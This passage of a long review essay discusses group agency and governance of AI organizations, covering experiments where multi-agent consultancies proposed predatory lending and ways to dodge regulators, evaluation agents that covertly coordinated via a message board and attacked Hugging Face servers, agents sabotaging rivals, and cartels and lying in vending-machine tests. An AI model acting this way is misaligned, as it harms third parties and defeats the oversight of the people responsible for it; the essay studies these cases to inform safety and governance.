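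Copies with different jobs, by contrast, see different information and answer different questions. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw on List and Pettit to suggest that AI agents could form fully automated corporations with beliefs and goals distinct from those of any member. Such a corporation might become superintelligent even if each agent were only about as capable as an ordinary person. By superintelligent, they mean able to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a problem for ten years. They consider it an open question how much a group of copies with different instructions can gain from working together.

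### Whether anyone can blame a mixed group

In July 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop at Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, on how AI systems compare with groups and whether they can be members of them. Kendy Hess, a philosopher and former corporate environmental lawyer, gave a keynote listed as "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology". The title suggests a view close to List's. David Storrs-Fox, who hosted the event, asked whether a group made up of humans and AI systems can deserve blame.

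In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox notes that we do not hold a dog morally guilty for dirtying a carpet, because it cannot understand moral matters. A company can understand them through its human members. Many philosophers think that current AI systems cannot, but a company with some AI members would still have human ones. However, Storrs-Fox holds that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that act, and that a mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

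Suppose an aircraft maker has a conscientious human ethics department but leaves the inspection and approval of door bolts entirely to AI systems. If a bad bolt causes a crash, the company may be no more culpable for approving it than a dog is for damaging a carpet. The executives could still be to blame for setting up the system that way.

A simpler solution would be to blame the company's human members as a group. Storrs-Fox replies that they may not be a group agent. A company's left-handed employees do not have goals of their own or act together as left-handed employees, and replacing every right-handed employee with an AI system would not change that. The only group agent may be the one that includes both the humans and the AI systems.

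His argument depends on the claim that AI systems cannot grasp moral matters. List's condition about moral judgment concerns only how a system functions, and he thinks engineers might one day build AI systems that meet it. On his view, an AI inspector that judged it wrong to ship a weak bolt, and could stop the shipment, might give the company what it needs. Storrs-Fox could reply that the inspector only produces the right words and actions, which returns to the dispute over whether something that functions as a belief is a real belief. Fourie considers the moral agency of companies and other non-human collectives contested even when they have no AI members.

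Storrs-Fox's point about position holds whichever side is right. The captains at Townsend Thoresen understood the danger of sailing with open doors, but they were not in a position to make the company act on it. An experiment with AI agents had a similar result.

### The same model, alone and in an organization

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with AI organizations, which are groups of AI agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. In the main experiment, every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic trains its models to follow a published set of principles, and "less aligned" here means further from those principles.

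Ten of the 12 tasks went to a consultancy of AI agents. Its managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so that a profitable but harmful solution was always available. The single agent received the same request and a list of the consultancy's roles, and was told to simulate a discussion among them. An AI grader then scored each proposal on its quality as a business plan and on how well it followed Anthropic's principles.

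The other two tasks went to an AI software team. One was to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones. The second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

On average, the organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues describe a regional bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The organization proposed finding customers in poor neighbourhoods and giving them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It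 also planned how to minimize attention from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the organization scored 0.8 and 0.35.

Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of this difference came from refusals, since an agent that declines to write a harmful proposal gets a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the difference was still 2.27 points. Crowdworkers who did not know which proposals came from organizations also rated 74 proposals on a scale from 0 to 1. They were not ethicists, and they agreed only moderately with the AI grader about individual proposals, but they also rated single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for organizations.

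Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and identified two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, and the agents given these tasks did not consider whether the whole plan was ethical. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the concerns did not spread because other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One agent had written a fairly balanced way of ranking news, yet approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

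Nurses and bank tellers would recognise both problems, but the experiment adds a degree of control that nobody has over human institutions. When a hospital behaves worse than its staff would alone, an observer can suspect that the worst people rose to the top. In the experiment, the same model filled every position, so the difference must have come from the roles, the instructions and the flow of messages. This is good evidence that an organisation's conduct can come mainly from its procedures. It is weaker evidence for group agency, because the experimenters supplied the business goal and an individualist can attribute each bad proposal to the agents that ignored the emails.

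The gap in ethics nearly closed in two of the three settings with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety when acting as an agent. The table gives the single agents' lead on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the first two settings, the organizations' business advantage nearly disappeared as well. In the third, the newer model made single agents and organizations more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change.

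An older Anthropic model, Sonnet 4, showed a large gap, but OpenAI's models showed an inconsistent gap or none. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in an organization. GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, so its organizations did worse at business than its single agents. When the researchers graded these models by OpenAI's published principles, single agents did better in only some scenarios, including the bank loans.

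All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The study also does not seem to have been independently replicated. It therefore shows that well-behaved agents can form a worse-behaved organization, but not how often current agents do. Across 90 randomly chosen consultancies with three to 16 agents, flat and hierarchical ones differed only slightly, and having more agents that had not been told to ignore ethics improved the ethics scores.

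### A measure of coordination

An organization can differ from a single agent without being an agent itself. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for statistical evidence that a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. Riedl also led the 2021 analysis of intelligence in human groups.

His measure uses a distinction between kinds of information. Suppose two clerks each toss a coin every morning to choose a red or a green flag, and a bell rings if the colours match. Someone who sees one flag learns nothing about the bell, while someone who sees both knows whether it will ring. The flags together carry one bit of information that neither carries alone, which researchers call synergy. If the second clerk always copied the first, and the bell rang for red, either flag would be enough. That shared information is called redundancy. In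 general, what two sources reveal about a result is the sum of four parts:

total = redundancy + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergy.

Riedl had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses, do not know how many players there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 54 and all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Agents that all react the same way will swing back and forth forever. To win, they have to behave differently from one another, for example with four guessing 6 and six guessing 5.

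One of his tests asks whether the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the agents' separate guesses do. If *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess adjusted for its equal share of the target, and *I* is the information in bits that one quantity gives about another, the score is

*I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next),

where the sum covers all ten agents. A positive score indicates synergy. Redundancy can push the score below zero even when there is some synergy, because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that has it.

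Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. When groups were tested individually, only about 3.5 per cent showed significant synergy, no more than expected by chance, but the groups taken together gave strong evidence of it in every condition. Agents with personas settled into more distinct roles, and the roles were most distinct among those also told to think about others.

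It is less clear that the test identifies the groups that worked best as a unit. In the test's most conservative version, the evidence for synergy was strongest for agents given only the rules and weakest for those told to think about others. Yet Riedl considers the agents told to think about others the most integrated, because the guesses of any three of them better predicted what the group would do next. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better, which suggests that agents need a shared aim as well as different roles.

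Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that nobody should call a system's behaviour emergent unless it carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for its task. This standard would be useful because people often say that a team of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts without giving any way to check. But synergy is not enough for agency, since the two flags and the bell have a full bit of it and have no goals. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition or consciousness from synergy, and notes that similar structures appear in the spread of contagion. His groups did pursue a goal, but every agent had it in its instructions, and the results come from one simple game. To show that a group was an agent, an experimenter would have to change the consequences of its guesses and see whether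 one goal for the whole group predicted its response better than ten separate goals did.

### The agents' message board

In 2026, AI agents organised themselves without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Each was supposed to work alone, but they found an internal service they could use as a message board. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) recounts an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

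The agents developed markers for claiming a resource, pausing an operation or vetoing it. Some became coordinators and assigned tasks, which others delegated further. When a coordinator disappeared, successors took over its projects. Some agents risked crashing or ending their own runs to get information that would help others. One agent promised to do this and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", but then asked for a delay. It agreed to go ahead after another agent reminded it of its commitment.

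Grinbaum calls the group that formed through these messages the Board, to distinguish it from the software that stored them. He considers it a social entity because nobody designed it, it outlasted particular agents, it was one body with many roles, and agents treated its demands as reasons to act. He does not claim that it meets every criterion of corporate agency. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions or mechanism for holding it responsible.

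The Board came close to being an institution, since its roles and rules persisted while its members changed. It also did more than the bathers who formed a human chain, because its stored messages let it keep track of many projects at once. But it lacked what matters most to the realist argument, the decision structure French describes, which lets a company tell which statements are its own and check new decisions against old ones. If two coordinators on the message board gave conflicting orders, the Board had no settled way to determine which order was its own.

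On the functional test, the Board is a borderline case. It had something like shared beliefs in its stored findings, and shared projects that guided what its members did. An observer would have to take the Board into account to explain why an agent would end its own run for the sake of strangers, but an individualist can say that the agent had read the messages and accepted what they asked. Grinbaum compares the Board's independence to that of queues and markets, which constrain people without being agents. He also cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, so "We should obey collective" is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems.

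### How AI could make institutions easier to understand

An institution that works through AI agents can leave unusually complete records. A hospital committee's minutes record its decisions but not the corridor conversation in which two members changed their minds. AI agents that communicate only through a message system leave a record of every word they exchange. Grinbaum points out that no human society has left such a detailed trace of how it formed.

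AI could also reduce how much information gets lost between levels. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive or politician might be able to "talk" to every employee or voter, so an organisation would need fewer layers. In the earlier example, only about half of a message survived a seven-level hierarchy, but 90 per cent would survive a single handover. A system that could hold 10,000 conversations at once could talk to every member of the hospital's staff for ten minutes and finish in ten minutes, while a nurse would need a working year.

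Whether this helps the nurse depends on what she can ask. A leader who hears from everyone learns a great deal about the members, which is legibility in Scott's original sense, but the members learn about the institution only if the leader answers their questions truthfully. All 10,000 staff can read the same memo and compare notes. If a leader instead gives each of them a different explanation for the eleven o'clock rule in private, they may never find out.

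AI systems can preserve know-how that would otherwise leave with the staff. Genewein and colleagues note that one can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory. If AI systems had made Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, the US government could have kept copies of them. The original workers didn't know that an impurity mattered, and the copies might not have known either, but investigators could have watched the copies make the material again.

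Copying AI members could help most with the hardest part of legibility, knowing what would change an institution's conduct. The causal test is hard to apply to an ordinary firm because an observer can rarely rerun a decision. With an AI organization, the observer can restore the agents to an earlier state, change one memo and run the decision again. Shen and colleagues did something like this when they ran each consultancy task 15 times and varied the organization's structure. A hospital with an AI discharge committee could test whether a complaint from the doctors would have changed the rule. This would work only if the agents behaved in the rerun as they do in real decisions, and only for members whom the hospital allowed to run the test.

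### How AI could make them harder to understand

Complete records are of little use if nobody has time to read them. At one item a minute, a person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read the messages and files from the message board. The investigators also had roughly 1,300 long transcripts, and delegated much of the analysis to AI systems. According to Grinbaum, some of these systems were too sympathetic to the agents they were investigating. Members of an institution would face the same difficulty. Genewein and colleagues open their report by encouraging human readers to ask an AI assistant for a summary. A nurse who relies on an AI summary of her hospital's records has to trust the system that wrote it, much as a committee has to trust the managers who pass on reports from the wards.

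Short accounts can also mislead by being too neat. Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon and so become a group in a single moment. He thinks people understand a gradual process more easily when they retell it with a beginning and a main character. Within days of the investigation's publication, press reports described a "hive mind". A reader looking for its leader might have picked a prominent coordinator that assigned many tasks, but this agent was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. Huising's managers made a similar mistake when they assumed somebody had designed their company's procedures.

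Speed makes this worse. If an AI committee can revise the discharge rule every hour, a nurse may still be working out the reason for one version when another replaces it. Genewein and colleagues also imagine economies in which vast numbers of AI agents trade through auctions and prices, with results that no participant could understand. Hayek thought people could use prices without understanding them, but those people usually had time to notice that tin had become expensive and to complain.

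The record may not include the reasons for a decision at all. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A nurse who asks an AI member of the committee why it voted for the rule will probably get a clear, polite answer, but she may have no way to tell whether it is true. She could learn more by checking which patients the committee has sent home early and what happened to them.

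## Proposals for governing institutions that include AI

Suppose the nurse finds that the AI committee has been sending frail patients home too soon. If she and her colleagues complain, the hospital has a reason to listen, because it cannot run its wards without nurses. If machines did the nursing as well, she could have the same evidence and the same right to complain, but the hospital would lose little by ignoring her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that almost everyone could lose influence in a similar way.

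### How people could lose influence without a revolt

Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
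4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. For example, a company can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that increase its profits.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to influence them, and perhaps eventually the ability to feed themselves.

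States have needed workers to pay taxes and soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and a government that loses the consent of too many citizens faces strikes or revolt. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. A state that drew its revenue from AI might resemble a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil and depends less on taxpayers. Rentier states tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

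People could lose influence over institutions without any AI system rebelling. A ministry might replace its clerks because software is cheaper, and an army might replace its soldiers because drones put fewer lives at risk. Each decision could be sensible on its own. People might also lose influence while they are still working. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could gradually come to reflect those values less, even while people still do part of it.

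The argument does not depend on institutions being agents. A market is not an agent, but it could still stop serving people who have nothing to sell, so an individualist can accept all six steps. The last step needs the most support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. For example, a hospital that replaced its nurses could hire nurses again as long as somebody knew how to train them.

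### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a sympathetic critic, argues that most of the danger disappears if AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what the people it works for want. People would lose their wages, but some would still own companies and other assets. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to these owners, and if they earned something, governments could tax it. Truthful AI advisers would warn political leaders and company heads that they were about to lose control. Only a few dozen people would then have to agree on how to prevent this, and they would have a reason to keep the agreement because they would deal with one another repeatedly. The critic estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a small group gaining extreme power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned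 AI.

One reply is that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. The systems that run a ministry will probably serve the ministry, and the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever the systems propose. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how much it collects. The example also weakens the reply, because English kings resisted losing their powers, and Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed.

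Group-agent realism affects this reply. If a ministry can hold judgments that none of its members hold, an AI system can serve it faithfully while going against the wishes of everyone who works there. For example, an AI manager aligned with the workers' company would have bought the safety guard even though every worker thought that was a mistake. If only people have goals, an AI system can be aligned only with particular people, which makes the critic's prediction of concentrated power more plausible. But individualists should still worry about rules that outlast the people who wanted them, since AI systems could keep applying such rules after all the clerks who might have objected have left.

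Other replies concern money and coordination. Owners keep their income only while a state protects their property. This is already true, but today a person who loses her savings can still earn a wage. Leaders who understand the danger may carry on because each fears falling behind, or because they cannot agree on how to divide the gains from stopping. Some might knowingly accept a lifetime of wealth in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

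The critic is probably right that the most powerful people would be hard to remove from power if their AI systems were aligned with them. But the critic is then conceding most of what matters to the nurse, who has no influence over the hospital whether a few owners control it or nobody does.

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control. It argues that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies rarely unite against one person. It also argues that checks and balances should survive because AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude and people can copy capable models cheaply. However, the argument for gradual disempowerment does not require collusion. Hospitals that compete fiercely could each stop hiring nurses for their own reasons,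 and competition protects a nurse from a bad employer only if another employer wants to hire her.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue uninterrupted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. A patient who gets the treatment she wants may not mind that she cannot direct the system that arranged it, but she would still need a way to object if the treatment was wrong.

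The critic also suggests leaving the problem until later, since a gradual change gives people time to understand it and respond. But people would be losing the influence they need to respond. Nurses, for example, can bargain for a say over the discharge committee more easily before the hospital replaces them than after. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Others have proposed more specific rules for particular institutions.

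### Companies that people own and AI runs

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheaper models. Three months later, FBI agents come to his door because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or on whose behalf.

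In Arbel and colleagues' terms, thin identity links an AI system's act to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks check who is behind an account. Thick identity establishes which AI systems together make up one agent with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty for harm affects the agent that caused it. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both, because owners often cannot foresee or monitor what their AI systems do. Similarly, if a shop assistant attacks a customer without warning, punishing only the shop would do little to deter him.

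Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A public registry would record its human owners, which would solve the problem of thin identity. An AI system acting for the company would have to present a digital credential that a bank or supplier could check against the registry. The system with the master key could do anything in the company's name, and could issue limited credentials to other systems, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Investigators could trace each credential back to the master key to find out who had authorised what.

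Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through incentives and selection, so nobody would have to work out each AI system's goals. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. Suppose a user has told the system with the master key to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy told to book one to Copenhagen offers to help. The first system might let the copy look up taxi fares, but it has good reason not to let the copy buy tickets. If the systems with master keys delegate this carefully, those with the most authority in an A-corp will share its goals.

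Some of those in charge of A-corps will mistakenly give authority to systems with conflicting goals. Their companies will waste money, run out of computing power and close, while better-organised ones survive. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave as coherent agents that respond to the law. Even if none of the AI systems in an A-corp cared about the law, those in charge would take precautions, because paying damages would leave less money for their goals.

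Human firms give some reason to doubt that selection works this well. Firms have competed for centuries, yet sales departments still give away profit to meet volume targets, and the managers Huising studied found that their companies ran on local fixes that interfered with one another. A firm can survive without being very coherent if its rivals are no more coherent. AI companies might fail faster and so improve faster, but some of the failures would hurt other people first.

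Limited liability also weakens the incentives. Arbel and colleagues would normally let owners lose no more than they had invested. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 can earn another $20,000 by doing something that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the company can lose at most the $70,000 it would then have. On average it would end up with

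0.9 × $70,000 = $63,000,

which is more than it started with, so it has a reason to take the risk. Courts can already pursue owners who leave a company with far too little money, and Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that it was necessary. Compulsory insurance might help too.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues think registered companies would make crime harder to hide, and propose eventually requiring AI agents to work through such companies for any significant public activity.

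They also consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating wealth. They answer that governments could tax the companies and share out the money, and that voters could keep AI out of critical sectors. This is true as long as voters have real power, but according to the argument for gradual disempowerment, they will lose it.

### Moral design or accepted liability

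An A-corp could respond to penalties without any grasp of right and wrong. List would require more before an autonomous AI system could make high-stakes decisions, for example in medicine, finance or war. He thinks regulators should allow this only if engineers have designed the system to function as a moral agent, an arrangement transfers liability for its actions to someone else, or both. A robot floor cleaner or an automated train in a tunnel would not raise the same concern, because neither can do much harm beyond a restricted environment.

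For its discharge committee to meet this condition, the hospital would have to show that the committee could judge that sending a frail patient home would be wrong and keep him in for that reason, or name a person or company that had accepted liability. This would deal with some responsibility gaps in advance, since victims would know whom to sue.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even a robot with all the abilities moral agency requires would not be responsible for its acts, because it acquired its values in a way that deprives it of autonomy. List could reply that parents shape their children's values too. The comparison is convincing only if the robot can later question the values it started with, as many adults do.

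If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, List's condition depends entirely on the transfer of liability. A transfer can ensure that victims receive compensation, but the party that accepts liability may not be the one that could have prevented the harm. A hospital that paid an insurer to take on the committee's liability might check the committee's decisions less carefully. The insurer could restore some of the hospital's incentive to check by raising its price after each bad discharge it learned of.

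### Institutional alignment

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that intelligence is social, even within one AI model. Models that reason step by step seem to improve their answers by simulating a debate among several points of view. Evans and colleagues expect future progress to depend on societies of people and AI systems working together. Developers commonly align a model by having people rate its answers and training it on the ratings, which treats alignment as a relationship between a model and its raters. Evans and colleagues propose institutional alignment, the design of institutions in which many agents cooperate, disagree and govern one another.

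In a hospital, one AI system might work to free beds while another tracks patients who come back within a week. A third could suspend discharges when the first two disagreed. The hospital would not need any of them to be perfectly aligned, just as a court does not need either side's lawyer to be impartial.

In *La explosión de inteligencia que se va a calcificar*, Ignacio Adrián Lerer, who studies how legal systems change, agrees with the general direction of this proposal but objects that it does not explain what causes institutions to become rigid. He argues that an institution with no built-in way to evolve will eventually become rigid. He proposes an index of how well a system of rules can generate and select useful changes without losing the coordination that makes it work. He tested his measures on 60 cases of labour reform, which may be weak evidence about AI agents.

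The complaint seems fair, and the proposal also needs a way to make agents do their jobs. Human institutions work partly because their members want wages and a good reputation and fear prison. An AI system in an auditor's role may have none of these motives. Roles alone are not enough, since Shen and colleagues' AI consultancies had managers and specialists but often behaved worse than a single agent. An A-corp's property would provide one kind of incentive. The designers also have to decide what happens when one agent objects to another's plan, and check that it does happen.

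### Testing the group as well as its parts

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups. In one incident, hackers divided a harmful project among different agents, and the safeguards failed because no single task looked dangerous enough. A monitor would have to consider the tasks together, as with the split withdrawals at the Bank of New England.

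Individually harmless instructions can also conflict. In one experiment, Anthropic instructed several agents to convert the same codebase, each to a different programming language. Some tried to shut the others down, and the conflict escalated to sabotage. Testing a single agent with one of these instructions would probably have revealed no problem.

Developers rarely run tests that could catch such problems. Apart from some basic tests of what groups of agents running one Anthropic model could do, Anderson found only one group test in developers' published safety reports, in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic's agents lied and formed illegal cartels, which the company attributed to particular parts of their training. The behaviour disappeared when the company left those parts out of a later model's training.

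Some of the evidence is less worrying. The OpenAI agents that shared a message board probably found it only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so tests of single agents might have given some warning. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off its monitoring for those evaluations. In Anthropic's research, coordinated groups found about as many software flaws as separate agents did with the same computation, though Anderson thinks coordination helps more in real attacks.

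Anderson mentions two ways of describing what went wrong on the message board. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. Realists and individualists may disagree about which description is right, but either way a tester would have to observe the agents together.

There are too many possible groups to test them all. Ten models can fill five roles in 100,000 ways, even before anyone varies the instructions. It therefore makes sense to test the particular group that a hospital or ministry plans to use, and to test it again after replacing a model. Tests of single agents are still worth doing because they take fewer resources and can show which member is at fault. Anderson also recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents it checks, ideally from a different family, since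 similar models may fail in the same circumstances.

### What the law requires now

Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires their directors to be natural persons. An AI system therefore cannot sit on their boards. The rule gives shareholders and courts someone to question, but directors who follow an AI system's advice on every decision may be unable to explain them.

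California and Illinois have passed laws for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

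The table compares what these laws and the proposals offer to an institution's human members and to people outside it.

| Measure | What members gain | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human directors | People they can try to persuade | People a court can question |
| Whistleblower protection | A safer way to report danger | Information from inside |
| Independent audits | A check on what managers tell them, if they can see the results | Evidence that does not come only from the company |
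| A-corp registry | Little, since AI systems do most of the work | A human owner to trace |
| List's condition | A reason for managers to listen to warnings | Someone to sue |
| Institutional alignment | A say, if people hold some of the checking roles | Protection, if the checks work |
| Group tests | Warning of how the AI systems will behave together | The same, if the institution publishes the results |

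Most of these measures mainly help outsiders, and the A-corp registry is the clearest case. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the surnames that Spanish officials assigned in the Philippines so that clerks could identify people, which is legibility in Scott's original sense. The registry would help a court find out who owned an A-corp, but it would not help people working with the company's AI systems understand why those systems had made a decision.

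Whistleblower protection helps members the most, because an employee can use it without understanding the whole institution. SB 53 adds protection mainly for employees of AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not help the nurse, whose hospital only uses AI. She would benefit more from a rule that let ward staff suspend a discharge until a doctor had reviewed it.

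Whistleblower protection also depends on people still doing the work. If a developer replaced most of its safety staff with AI systems, fewer employees would know enough to report a danger, and regulators would have to rely more on audits.
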